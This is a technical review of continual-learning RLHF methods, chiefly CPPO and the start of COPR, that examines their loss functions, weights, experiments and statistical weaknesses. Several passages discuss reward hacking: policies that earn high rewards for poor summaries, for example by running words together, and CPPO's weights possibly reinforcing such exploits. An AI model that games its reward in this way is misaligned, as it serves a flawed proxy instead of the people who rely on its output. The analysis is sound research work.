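Several substitutions turn this into something a developer can train on. Zhang and colleagues replace the reward with PPO's advantage, add the clipping, and swap the KL divergence for a cheaper penalty. They then replace all-or-nothing membership of $D_1$ and $D_2$ with the weights α and β, which can take any positive value. The policy maximises

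$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\alpha(x,y)\, L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_i - \beta(x,y)\, L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i - c\, L^{\mathrm{VF}}_i\big],$$

$$L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_{t-1}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big)^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens of the answer. $L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is PPO's clipped term and $L^{\mathrm{KR}}$ is the knowledge retention penalty. $L^{\mathrm{VF}}$ is the squared error of the critic, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come and so supplies the expectation behind the advantage. The constant $c$ sets its weight. With α = 1 and β = 0 for every answer, CPPO is ordinary PPO.

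Zhang and colleagues justify the continuous weights by arguing that too few answers would fall into $D_1$ and $D_2$. They cite Cantelli's inequality, by which at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of the values in any distribution can lie more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean. But they use $k = 0.85$, for which the limit is 58%, so the inequality doesn't show that such answers are rare. In a normal distribution, about 20% of values would lie that far above the mean. A share of 20% is still a reasonable argument for weights, because a strict rule would leave the other 80% of the batch out of each half of the objective.

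### Why a squared gap replaces the KL divergence

CPPO uses the squared gap instead of the KL divergence to save memory. The KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary at each position in an answer. In the paper's summarization experiments, one round of training uses 512 summaries of up to 50 tokens, and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Storing the previous policy's full distributions would take 1.28 billion numbers, or 2.56 GB at two bytes each. (The paper gives 1.28 GB because it drops the factor of two from its own calculation.) The squared gap requires only the probability of the token that appears at each position, which comes to 25,600 numbers, or about 51 KB.

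*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) explains that the shortcut works because half the squared difference between two log-probabilities, averaged over samples, is close to the KL divergence when the distributions are close. In a test on two normal distributions, the estimate was off by 0.2% when the true divergence was 0.005 and by 25% when it was 0.5. The approximation should therefore be most accurate early in a task, before the policy has moved far from $\pi_{t-1}$. CPPO leaves out the factor of one half, which only doubles the penalty's weight.

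Training depends on the gradient of the penalty more than on its value. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), half the squared gap has exactly the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{t-1})$ when the samples come from the current policy. PPO takes several steps on each batch, so its samples are slightly out of date. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that an exact gradient then requires reweighting the samples. CPPO doesn't do this for its penalty, but the error is probably small because clipping keeps the policy close to the version that generated the batch.

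The squared gap also suits a method that weights answers individually. The usual sampled estimate of KL divergence is the plain difference in log-probability, which is negative for about half the samples. Multiplying a negative estimate by a larger β would encourage drift on that answer. The squared gap is zero when a token's probability has not changed and positive when it has risen or fallen. Doubling or halving the probability gives a squared gap of 0.48.

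### Five types of answer

CPPO calculates the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each batch, and does the same for the probabilities. A value counts as high if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and low if it is at least 0.85 below. These thresholds give five types of answer:

| Type | Probability | Reward | α (learning) | β (retention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | high | high | raised | raised |
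| Overfitting | high | low | raised | lowered |
| High-variance | low | high | raised | lowered |
| Noisy | low | low | lowered | lowered |
| Normal | at least one of the two is in the middle range | | unchanged | unchanged |

Raising α enlarges PPO's step, and the sign of the advantage determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. An overfitting answer is bad but likely, so its advantage is usually negative and a larger α lowers its probability faster. The retention penalty would slow this down by holding the answer at its old probability, so CPPO lowers β. A high-variance answer is good but rare, so a larger α usually raises its probability, and the penalty would again slow the change.

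Noisy answers are bad and unlikely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning from them leads the policy to exploit errors in the reward model, so CPPO reduces both weights. High-performance answers are good and likely, and CPPO raises both weights to consolidate them.

Most answers are normal, meaning they fall into none of these four types. If probability and reward were independent and each followed a bell curve, about 84% of answers would be normal and about 4% would belong to each of the four types, or roughly 20 answers per type in a batch of 512. For normal answers, CPPO amounts to PPO with a uniform retention penalty.

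CPPO's treatment of high-variance answers also departs from the idealised objective. Under that objective, the policy would not learn from a rare answer with a high reward, because the answer falls outside $D_1$. The high reward would also place the answer in $D_2$, so the penalty would preserve its low probability. The weights instead increase learning from such answers and weaken the penalty. This is more sensible, because the policy should learn good answers that it seldom gives. But it means that the final rule is based more on intuition about the five types of answer than on the objective it is supposed to implement.

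#### When learning and retention conflict

For high-performance answers, the two raised weights partly work against each other. PPO pushes the probability of a good answer up, while the penalty pulls it back toward its earlier value. In the earlier example, the chances of the two correct answers, B and C, rise from 30% and 10% to 75% and 25%. Both become 2.5 times as likely, so if each answer is a single token, the squared gap is 0.84 for either one. Raising β increases the penalty on this improvement.

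*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to retain good answers without this conflict. It considers tasks in which a checker can mark each answer right or wrong. Let $q$ be the old policy's chance of a correct answer and $z$ the new policy's. The full KL divergence then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \| \pi_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(q \| z) + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\mathrm{old}} \| \pi^+_\theta) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\mathrm{old}} \| \pi^-_\theta).$$

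The superscripts restrict each policy to its correct (+) or incorrect (−) answers. The term $\mathrm{KL}(q \| z)$ compares the two policies' chances of success and keeps the policy's accuracy near its old level, while the last term preserves the proportions among its incorrect answers. The paper's method, CoKL, penalises only the change in proportions among correct answers. In the example, B is three times as likely as C both before and after the update, so the penalty is zero.

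The paper proves that with the full KL penalty and an imperfect old policy, even the best attainable policy gives some wrong answers, while with CoKL the best policy is always correct. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that a method should retain good behaviour selectively, but it also shows that using a larger β on good answers is a crude way to do so. Human preferences can rarely be checked as right or wrong, though CoKL can also use a score with a cut-off.

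#### Problems with the thresholds

CPPO's sorting step compares raw rewards across answers to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry model gives little basis for this, because it fixes only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If the reward model scores all summaries of one post highly, a mediocre summary of that post may count as high-performance. PPO is less exposed to this problem because its critic can learn to predict high rewards on that post, and PPO subtracts the prediction from the reward.

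The probability threshold has a more practical problem. The paper applies it to the generation probability of the answer, which for a whole summary is the product of all its token probabilities. A 50-token summary whose tokens have probability 0.6 is about 9,000 times as likely as one whose tokens have probability 0.5. A few answers would therefore dominate the mean and standard deviation, pushing the lower threshold below zero, so no answer could count as noisy or high-variance. A working implementation probably needs a per-token average or something similar.

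### From types to weights

Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to set the weights. The heuristic version uses fixed formulas. Let $z_P$ be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's probability exceeds the batch mean, and $z_R$ the same for its reward. For three of the four special types, α depends on $z_P$ and β on $z_R$. To raise or lower a weight, CPPO uses

$$\text{raised} = \min\!\Big(2.5,\; \frac{z}{k}\Big), \qquad \text{lowered} = \max\!\Big(0.5,\; 2 + \frac{z}{k}\Big).$$

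Both formulas give 1 at the threshold, and the bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 stop any answer from counting for too little or too much.

Take an answer whose probability is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and whose reward is 1.275 above. With $k = 0.85$ it is high-performance, and

$$\alpha = \frac{1.7}{0.85} = 2, \qquad \beta = \frac{1.275}{0.85} = 1.5.$$

If the answer's reward is instead 1.275 standard deviations below the mean, it becomes an overfitting answer. Its α is still 2, but β falls to $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, the lower bound. The ratio of learning weight to retention weight rises from 4:3 to 4:1.

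The ratio can also favor retention. An answer with a reward two standard deviations above the mean and a probability only 0.9 standard deviations above gets α = 1.06 and β = 2.35. CPPO can therefore give the most weight to retention on the best-scoring answers. A small change in reward can also change the weights sharply. If the reward in the first example were 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, the answer would be normal and α would be 1, but at 0.85, α would be 2.

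For high-variance answers, the printed formulas contradict the rest of the paper. They too raise α according to probability and lower β according to reward, but here the probability is low and the reward is high. With $z_P = -1.7$ and $z_R = 1.275$, they give

$$\alpha = \min(2.5,\, -2) = -2, \qquad \beta = \max(0.5,\, 2 + 1.5) = 3.5.$$

A negative α reverses the sign of PPO's term, so training would make a good answer less likely, while the large β would penalise any change. The paper requires both weights to be positive, with α above its normal value and β below it. Swapping probability and reward in the two formulas meets both conditions, giving α = 1.5 and β = 0.5. The printed formulas are probably a misprint, but anyone implementing CPPO from the paper would need to correct them.

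#### Learned weights

The other version finds the weights by gradient descent. Each answer in the batch gets two adjustable parameters, which a sigmoid function maps into the range from 0.5 to 2.5. The optimiser then minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{coef}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha - 1)^2 + (\beta - 1)^2\big] + \tau\,(\text{sum of differences}),$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. Each difference expresses one entry in the table of types. For example, $\alpha_{\mathrm{normal}} - \alpha_{\mathrm{high\text{-}performance}}$ is negative when high-performance answers have the larger α, as they should. The squared terms keep the weights near 1. CPPO discards all these parameters after the batch and starts again with the next one.

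The name "learned" is slightly misleading, because this loss doesn't measure whether the policy's reward is rising or its old behaviour is surviving. The loss also uses each answer's type but not its distance from the mean. When the loss is at its minimum, all answers of the same type in a batch have the same weights, whereas the heuristic formulas give more extreme answers more extreme weights.

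The weights on normal answers don't stay at exactly 1 either. Adding up the differences leaves $+2\tau$ on their α and $-2\tau$ on their β, so the optimiser lowers α and raises β. Because most answers in the batch are normal, the learned version may lean slightly toward retention overall. Zhang and colleagues ask that each weight average 1 across the batch, but the squared terms only encourage this, and the heuristic formulas don't enforce it.

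Finding the weights adds little computation. It took about 8 seconds per round, while generating the answers took about 400 seconds with the small version of GPT-2 and about 1,600 with the largest.

### One round of training

The policy for the first task starts as the supervised model, which also serves as the "previous policy" in the penalty. For each task, training then goes as follows:

1. Update the reward model on the new comparisons, using MAS to protect the parameters that mattered for earlier ones.
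2. Have the policy write answers to the new task's prompts.
3. Record each answer's probability, reward and advantage.
4. Sort the answers into types and compute α and β.
5. Update the policy several times on the CPPO loss, keeping the weights fixed.
6. Return to step 2 with new answers.

In the Reddit experiments, training runs for 100 rounds. Each round uses 512 answers and passes over them four times in batches of eight, which gives 256 updates per round.

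The published algorithm is ambiguous about which policy generates the answers. It labels that policy $M_{t-1}$ in every round, which would normally mean the finished policy from the previous task. If so, the policy being trained would never learn from its own answers, and CPPO would lose the on-policy sampling that seems to protect PPO from forgetting. Zhang and colleagues say that the generation step is the same as in PPO, so the label more likely means the latest version of the policy. The penalty, however, has to be anchored to the frozen policy from the previous task. If it were anchored to the version from one round earlier, it would limit how fast the policy changes, much as clipping does, but would not specifically preserve anything from earlier tasks. The algorithm also refers to the version of the loss with all-or-nothing membership, although it has just computed the weights.

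The settings also include the standard KL penalty of RLHF, with a starting weight of 0.1, as one of the software library's defaults. So two separate terms probably pull the policy toward its predecessor.

### What carries the old preferences forward

The idealised objective applies the penalty to old prompts, but the algorithm applies it only to new ones. The change happens early in the derivation, when Zhang and colleagues start writing prompt and answer as a single symbol. Both averages then run over the same batch, and $S_{t-1}$ disappears. This lets CPPO work without stored data, but it means the theory describes a different method from the algorithm.

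Li and Hoiem (2016) made the same substitution in *Learning without Forgetting*, where they taught an image classifier new categories without its old training images. They recorded the original network's outputs for the old categories on the new images, then trained the network to keep those outputs. They warned that the new images might be a poor sample of the old domain, but the method still preserved old performance well in their experiments. The developers of A-LTM, a nearly identical method, found much larger drops in old performance and concluded that old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks, since they added small datasets to a network trained on a large one and A-LTM's developers did the reverse.

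As described earlier, Shenfeld et al. and Luo et al. disagree about whether a language model's drift on new prompts predicts forgetting well. Luo et al. found the KL penalty unreliable, although it raised GRPO's final accuracy by 3.7 points in their 4-billion-parameter model.

CPPO's main experiment is a favourable case for the penalty because both tasks involve summarizing Reddit posts. A penalty computed on summaries of travel posts can plausibly preserve much of what the policy learned about summarizing relationship posts. It would do less to preserve the ability to write a cheerful ending to a film review, because summarizing travel posts doesn't require that ability.

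Even on similar prompts, the penalty covers only answers that the current policy still generates. The idealised objective samples from the previous policy, so a good old answer would keep appearing in the data after the current policy had stopped generating it. Under the most plausible reading of the algorithm, that answer stops appearing in the batches, so the penalty no longer acts on it. CoKL avoids both problems by storing prompts with the old policy's correct answers, but this requires keeping some data.

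Old preferences can also survive in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the updated model $r_t$ scores answers to old prompts about as $r_{t-1}$ did. This was roughly true in their Reddit experiment, where the protected reward model's accuracy on the first task's comparisons fell only from 74.4% to 72.0%. But the algorithm never scores answers to old prompts, so $r_t$ must apply the old preferences to the new prompts, which is harder to check.

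If the reward model does forget, CPPO can make the damage worse. For example, the first task might teach the policy to mention uncertainty in its summaries, and the reward model might lose this preference during the second. Summaries that mention uncertainty may then get low scores while the policy is still likely to write them. CPPO classes them as overfitting, raises α so that the policy unlearns them faster, and lowers the β that would have protected them. This is useful if people no longer want uncertainty mentioned, but CPPO responds in the same way if they still want it and the reward model has forgotten the preference.

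## What did the CPPO experiments show?

CPPO's summaries scored well above PPO's in the main experiment, but most of the lead was already present after the first task, before the policy had any earlier preferences to forget. The result is therefore stronger evidence that CPPO stabilizes the training of small models than that it preserves old preferences. In a later test with a much larger model, the difference between CPPO and PPO was too small to distinguish from chance.

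### Two rounds of Reddit summaries

Zhang and colleagues split the TL;DR dataset, in which people compare pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts, into two tasks by forum. Task 1 was r/relationships, with 52,243 comparisons for training, and task 2 combined 28 other categories, with 40,291. During task 2, only iterated RLHF could use the data from task 1.

The policy was the small version of GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters. The reward model, GPT-2-XL, was roughly ten times as large. The judge model, GPT-J, was about five times larger than the reward model and learned from the preferences in both tasks. It matched the human choice in 76% of test comparisons.

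The reward model forgot some of task 1, and MAS halved the loss:

| Reward model | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 74.4% | – |
| After task 2, with MAS | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| After task 2, without MAS | 69.7% | 75.0% |

MAS barely reduced accuracy on task 2. The difference between 72.0% and 69.7% on task 1 is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is only 0.2 points with about 45,000 test comparisons.

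Protecting the reward model also helped the policy. PPO's judge score on r/relationships fell by 0.144 during task 2 when it trained against the unprotected reward model, and by 0.080 when it trained against the protected one. This is the clearest continual-learning result in the paper, and it doesn't depend on CPPO's weights, because any method with a reward model can protect it with MAS. CPPO and the older continual methods in the comparison all used the protected reward model.

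HN-PPO, which uses a second network to generate the policy's parameters, was the best of the older continual methods, though two others scored within 0.03 of it.

| Method | Judge score after task 1 | Change on task 1 posts during task 2 | Final judge score, both tasks | Final ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unprotected reward model | 2.629 | −0.144 | 2.502 | 0.186 |
| PPO | 2.629 | −0.080 | 2.612 | 0.188 |
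| Iterated RLHF | 2.629 | −0.061 | 2.666 | 0.200 |
| HN-PPO | 2.859 | −0.028 | 2.846 | 0.201 |
| CPPO, heuristic weights | 3.020 | +0.164 | 3.099 | 0.179 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.180 | +0.161 | 3.207 | 0.179 |

(The paper gives the changes with the opposite sign, as forgetting scores, so CPPO's are negative.)

Judge scores have no natural unit, but if they follow the Bradley-Terry model, CPPO's lead of 0.595 means that people would prefer its summary to PPO's roughly 64% of the time. This lead is large compared with the variation between runs (0.11 for learned CPPO and 0.19 for PPO), but iterated RLHF's lead over PPO is not.

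CPPO did worse on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Its final score of 0.179 was below PPO's 0.188 and well below the 0.237 of the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. On task 2 alone, learned CPPO scored 0.164 and iterated RLHF 0.211. If the final figure is an average over all test posts, learned CPPO's ROUGE on r/relationships fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 during task 2, while PPO's barely changed from 0.196. The scores varied a good deal between runs, so this is weak evidence that CPPO forgot more, but it doesn't support the claim that CPPO improved on the old task.

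A good summary can get a low ROUGE score if it uses different words from the reference summary. ChatGPT's summaries of the same posts had a ROUGE score of only 0.193 but the highest judge score, 3.242.

### Better memory or steadier training?

Learned CPPO scored 0.551 higher than PPO after task 1 and 0.595 higher after task 2. If PPO had not got worse on the old posts, its final score would have been about 2.66 instead of 2.61, so forgetting explains less than a tenth of the final gap.

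CPPO's lead over PPO on the r/relationships posts grew from 0.551 to 0.792 during task 2, but two-thirds of that growth came from CPPO's improvement and one-third from PPO's decline. Both tasks consist of summarizing Reddit posts, so a policy that is still learning to summarize can get better at the old posts by training on new ones.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of such an improvement, using a post by a woman whose boyfriend always chose his friends over her. After task 1, CPPO's summary mostly copied her sentences. After task 2, it was shorter and covered the main points, and its judge score rose from 1.75 to 1.82. PPO with the unprotected reward model wrote that "the boyfriend has been with his boyfriend for three years". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because the word "boyfriend" hardly appears in task 2. Yet that summary still scored 1.44, which under the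 Bradley-Terry model means that people would prefer it to CPPO's about 41% of the time. That is too high for a nonsensical summary, so the judge score is a crude measure of quality.

The comparison with iterated RLHF also provides little evidence about memory. CPPO beat iterated RLHF by 0.54, although retraining on all the data is supposed to be the upper bound. Iterated RLHF used ordinary PPO, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to PPO's instability. Retraining on all the data with CPPO would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the algorithm, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

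NLPO's results also support the stability explanation. NLPO is a version of PPO that stops the policy from choosing unlikely words. It has no mechanism for remembering earlier tasks, but its score on the old posts fell by only 0.012, a smaller drop than any continual method except CPPO had.

#### Tests with nothing to remember

Zhang and colleagues also ran CPPO on three single tasks: finding short paths through a graph, writing positive film reviews, and summarizing news articles. Because there was no previous task, the retention penalty kept the policy close to its pre-trained starting point. CPPO reached higher rewards than PPO on all three, and PPO was unstable on the film reviews. The paper shows these results only as training curves, but they do indicate that CPPO's advantage doesn't require a sequence of tasks.

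#### What the weights contribute

The ablations fix one of CPPO's two weights and let the other vary. As before, α controls learning and β controls retention.

| Version | Judge score after task 1 | Judge score on task 2 | Change on task 1 posts during task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.180 | 3.085 | +0.161 |
| CPPO, heuristic weights | 3.020 | 2.978 | +0.164 |
| α fixed at 1 | 2.837 | 2.745 | +0.031 |
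| β fixed at 1 | 2.476 | 2.520 | −0.051 |
| β fixed at 0 (no retention penalty) | 2.012 | 2.436 | −0.142 |
| PPO (α at 1, β at 0) | 2.629 | 2.687 | −0.080 |

Varying α without a retention penalty made the policy much worse than PPO. This makes sense, because α mostly enlarges the training steps on unusual answers, and without the penalty nothing restrains the policy. The penalty also reduced forgetting, even if retention contributes little to the main result. With α varying, raising β from 0 to 1 cut the loss on old posts from 0.142 to 0.051.

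It's harder to explain why fixing β at 1 lowered the score so much. By the estimate in the previous section, only about one answer in six gets a special weight, yet letting β vary on those answers improved the score after task 1 by at least 0.54 points. The table also lacks the most natural control, PPO with a uniform retention penalty (both weights at 1). In the training curves, that version learns more steadily than plain PPO but more slowly than CPPO. The nearest equivalent with a final score is Learning without Forgetting, which also penalises drift in the policy's outputs. It scored 2.822 after task 1, almost the same as CPPO with α fixed. A uniform penalty may therefore provide a fair part of the gain over PPO, with the two weights adding the rest only when used together.

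Zhang and colleagues describe CPPO as insensitive to its settings. This holds after task 1, where all eleven variations scored above 2.98. On task 2, three of the eleven fell below HN-PPO's 2.868, though all eleven beat PPO. The main results for both versions of CPPO used the best settings tried, while PPO used the software library's defaults, so some of CPPO's advantage over PPO may come from tuning.

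#### How strong was the PPO baseline?

Other teams have trained PPO successfully on the same summarization task, but with larger models and batches. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's original work on TL;DR with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. Training went well at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 preferred their best large model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. At 1 billion parameters, two of the four runs failed: the policies earned high rewards by running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy in the CPPO experiment was about one-eighth the size of these 1-billion-parameter models.

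Huang and colleagues made four updates per 512 answers, each based on the whole batch. The CPPO experiments made 256, each based on eight answers. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and more updates give the policy more chances to move away from the version that generated the answers. An extra penalty on that movement is especially useful under these conditions.

The effect of batch size depends on the task. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), PPO with a batch of 64 did almost as well on dialogue as an improved version with larger batches. On introductory programming problems, PPO with the small batch lowered the success rate from the supervised model's 38.6% to 18.0%, while the improved version raised it to 42.3%. Summarization is probably closer to dialogue, so the small batches alone may not explain PPO's weakness, but a PPO run with larger batches would have been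 a better baseline.

### Three tasks with a larger model

For a harder test, Zhang and colleagues turned to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains answers to questions on 18 Reddit forums and uses readers' votes to infer which answers people preferred. They wanted tasks between which preferences would transfer badly. To find them, they trained a separate Llama-7B reward model on each forum, tested every model on all 18, and recorded how far its accuracy fell outside its own forum. They then sorted the forums into three groups of six so that the largest falls lay between groups:

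- Task 1 included science fiction, anthropology, simple explanations and debates in which users try to change someone's mind.
- Task 2 included engineering, cooking, physics, philosophy and academic life.
- Task 3 included legal advice, baking, medicine, history and veterinary questions.

This is a better way to build a difficult sequence than grouping forums by apparent subject, because it measures transfer directly. But it produces some odd divisions, such as cooking in task 2 and baking in task 3. It also selects for difficulty in the reward model, which doesn't guarantee that the policy will forget.

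Llama-7B served as both the policy and the reward model, and training updated only the policy's top eight layers. The judge was SteamSHP, a preference model that Stanford researchers had trained on all 18 forums and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The table shows averages over three seeds and the variation between runs.

| Method | AA | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in sequence | 0.832 ± 0.006 | −0.022 ± 0.009 |
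| PPO | 0.874 ± 0.043 | −0.017 ± 0.035 |
| Iterated RLHF | 0.879 ± 0.049 | −0.000 ± 0.019 |
| CPPO, heuristic weights | 0.883 ± 0.043 | −0.015 ± 0.032 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 0.890 ± 0.042 | −0.013 ± 0.030 |

CPPO has the highest average accuracy, but it leads PPO by only 0.016, and each method's scores vary by more than twice that. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for CPPO's advantage is about −0.08 to +0.11, which is compatible with a useful gain, no gain, or a loss. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.016 with this much noise would take more than 100 runs of each method.

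The methods may still differ even though their scores overlap. The runs may have been paired, with CPPO and PPO sharing a seed and perhaps a reward model, so CPPO could have consistently beaten PPO while both scores rose and fell together. The paper doesn't report scores for individual seeds, so readers can't check. Even if CPPO had won all three pairs, there would be a one in eight chance of that happening if the methods were equally good. Three seeds are normal in this field, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which used eight for most of its own experiments.

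The test is even less informative about forgetting. PPO lost only 0.017 per old task, so CPPO had little forgetting to prevent, and their backward transfer scores differ by 0.004. Iterated RLHF kept old performance best, but its lead is also within the noise.

Zhang and colleagues report that training was much more stable with Llama-7B than with the GPT-2 models. With Llama-7B, CPPO's advantage over PPO also largely disappeared. This would happen if CPPO mainly corrects instability in small models, but the dataset and the judge also changed, so model size may not be the reason.

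### Human ratings

Zhang and colleagues also had people rate summaries of 100 Reddit posts. Human-written summaries averaged 4.90, ChatGPT's 4.76, CPPO's 4.73 and PPO's 4.37. The difference between CPPO and PPO has a p-value of 0.037, so a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the two were equally good.

The human ratings are useful support for CPPO because they don't depend on the judge model, but the support is modest, with only one trained model per method. The paper doesn't report how many people gave ratings or whether they knew which system had written each summary. Both policies were GPT-2-XL, whereas the main results used the small GPT-2, and the paper doesn't state whether the rated policies had trained on the two tasks in sequence. The ratings therefore suggest that CPPO writes better summaries than PPO, but they don't show that it retains more of what it learned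 earlier.

The judge may also overrate CPPO's summaries. In the main experiment, it scored them 3.207 and human-written ones 2.903, but the human raters showed no such preference for CPPO, even with a policy ten times larger. The judge and the reward model learned from many of the same comparisons, so they probably share some mistakes, and a policy that exploits those mistakes will get high scores from both.

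### Over-optimization

Zhang and colleagues warn that policies trained with either PPO or CPPO can get high rewards for poor summaries. When they trained the small GPT-2 for 100,000 steps, about four times as long as in the main experiment, the reward model's scores were far above the judge's by the end. They recommend checking the policy with a separate reward model, stopping early, and using a larger policy.

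The advice about larger policies is based on a misreading of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and measured when higher scores from the smaller models stopped bringing better answers. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached that point at almost the same distance from their starting models. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help, but adding comparisons brings diminishing returns. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a scaling law in which the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise it by about 3%.

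Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point but didn't improve the best quality the policy could reach. CPPO's retention penalty is similar to a KL penalty, and the CPPO experiments didn't include a comparison with PPO stopped at its best point, so some of CPPO's lead could come from stopping PPO too late.

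Over-optimization could get worse over a long sequence of tasks, because each CPPO policy starts from the last one. Wolf and colleagues tested this arrangement over four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. Policies that started from an over-optimized predecessor did not recover. Pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the supervised model gave the most reliable results. The preferences stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't directly test learning new tasks.

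CPPO's weights do little to stop the policy from learning answers that exploit the reward model. They reduce learning from unlikely answers with low rewards, but these answers have high rewards. Once the policy generates them often, CPPO classes them as high-performance and raises both their learning weight and their retention weight, which strengthens the exploit and then helps to preserve it.

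## How does COPR use earlier policies as constraints?

COPR (continual optimal policy regularization) trains the policy on ranked answers, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. For each prompt, it calculates how likely the ranked answers should be relative to one another and trains the policy to match those proportions. It also stores some of the proportions from each task and penalises the policy for departing from them later.

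COPR uses the policy from the previous task as the starting point for each new target, and the stored targets from all older tasks as constraints.

### A target that COPR can compute

The ideal policy for task $t$ is the previous policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), but nobody can compute its normalising constant, $Z_t(x)$. DPO removes the constant by comparing two answers. COPR removes it by looking only at the set of answers that people ranked, $\mathcal{Y}_x$, and asking what share of the set's total probability each answer should have:

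$$P^*_t(y \mid \mathcal{Y}_x) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r_t(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}_x} \pi_{t-1}(y' \mid x)\, \exp\big(r_t(x,y')/\beta\big)}.$$

The *COPR* paper calls these shares the sampling distribution. $Z_t(x)$ cancels because it would appear in every term. Any amount that the reward adds equally to all answers to the prompt also cancels.

The policy in training has shares of its own, $P_\theta(y \mid \mathcal{Y}_x)$, which are its probabilities for the ranked answers divided by their sum. COPR minimises the average squared difference between the logarithms of the two:

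$$J^{\mathrm{fit}}_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}_x|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} \big[\log P_\theta(y \mid \mathcal{Y}_x) - \log P^*_t(y \mid \mathcal{Y}_x)\big]^2.$$

COPR uses a squared loss instead of the more obvious KL divergence, which weights each answer by the policy's current share. According to the paper, a good answer that the policy rarely gives would hardly count under that weighting. For example, if the preferred answer in a pair has a share of 0.1% and a target of 0.4%, the squared loss pushes the policy toward the target about 1,000 times as hard as the KL divergence does. The answers come from a fixed dataset rather than from the policy, so there is no particular reason to weight them by the policy's probabilities.

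### A reward made from ranks

The formula needs a reward for each answer, but COPR has only a ranking. It assigns rewards by rank, from $j = 1$ for the worst answer to $j = J$ for the best:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(x, y_j) = r_x \cdot \frac{2j - J - 1}{J - 1}, \qquad r_x \sim \mathrm{Beta}(J-1,\, 2).$$

The rewards are evenly spaced between $-r_x$ and $r_x$. For two answers they are $-r_x$ and $r_x$, and for four they are $-r_x$, $-r_x/3$, $r_x/3$ and $r_x$. $r_x$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1 from a distribution with mean $(J-1)/(J+1)$, where $J$ is the number of answers. The mean is 1/3 for two answers and 3/5 for four.

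The even spacing comes from the start of reward-model training. If all rewards start near zero, the Bradley-Terry loss raises an answer's reward by half a step for every answer it beats and lowers it by the same amount for every answer that beats it. With four answers, the changes from best to worst are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 steps. Further training would make the spacing uneven, but COPR deliberately uses a reward that underfits. The paper cites Azar and colleagues (2023), who argue that RLHF is more robust than DPO partly because its reward models don't fit the comparisons perfectly.

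The Beta distribution has a less direct justification. If $J$ rewards were independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the gap between the highest and lowest would follow Beta$(J-1, 2)$. COPR uses a value drawn from this Beta distribution as the distance from the middle to either end, so the gap is twice that value. The doubling is harmless because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

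The random draw is harder to defend because it contains no information about how strongly people preferred one answer to the other. A pair with an obvious winner can get a small reward gap, and a near-tie can get a large one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps imply that people would choose the winner of any pair between 50% and 88% of the time. COPR's reward therefore can't distinguish a dangerous answer from a slightly clumsy one, as a trained reward model could.

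### One pair of answers

Suppose the previous policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.03, with $r_x = 1/3$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The preferred answer's share of the pair is currently 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. The rewards are 1/3 and −1/3, and dividing them by β gives 2/3 and −2/3. The target share is therefore

$$P^* = \frac{0.02\, e^{2/3}}{0.02\, e^{2/3} + 0.03\, e^{-2/3}} = \frac{0.0390}{0.0390 + 0.0154} \approx 0.72.$$

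The fitting loss starts at 0.45, drops to zero when the preferred answer's share reaches 0.72, and rises again if the share goes higher. At a share of 0.99, the loss is 5.6, so COPR would push the share back down.

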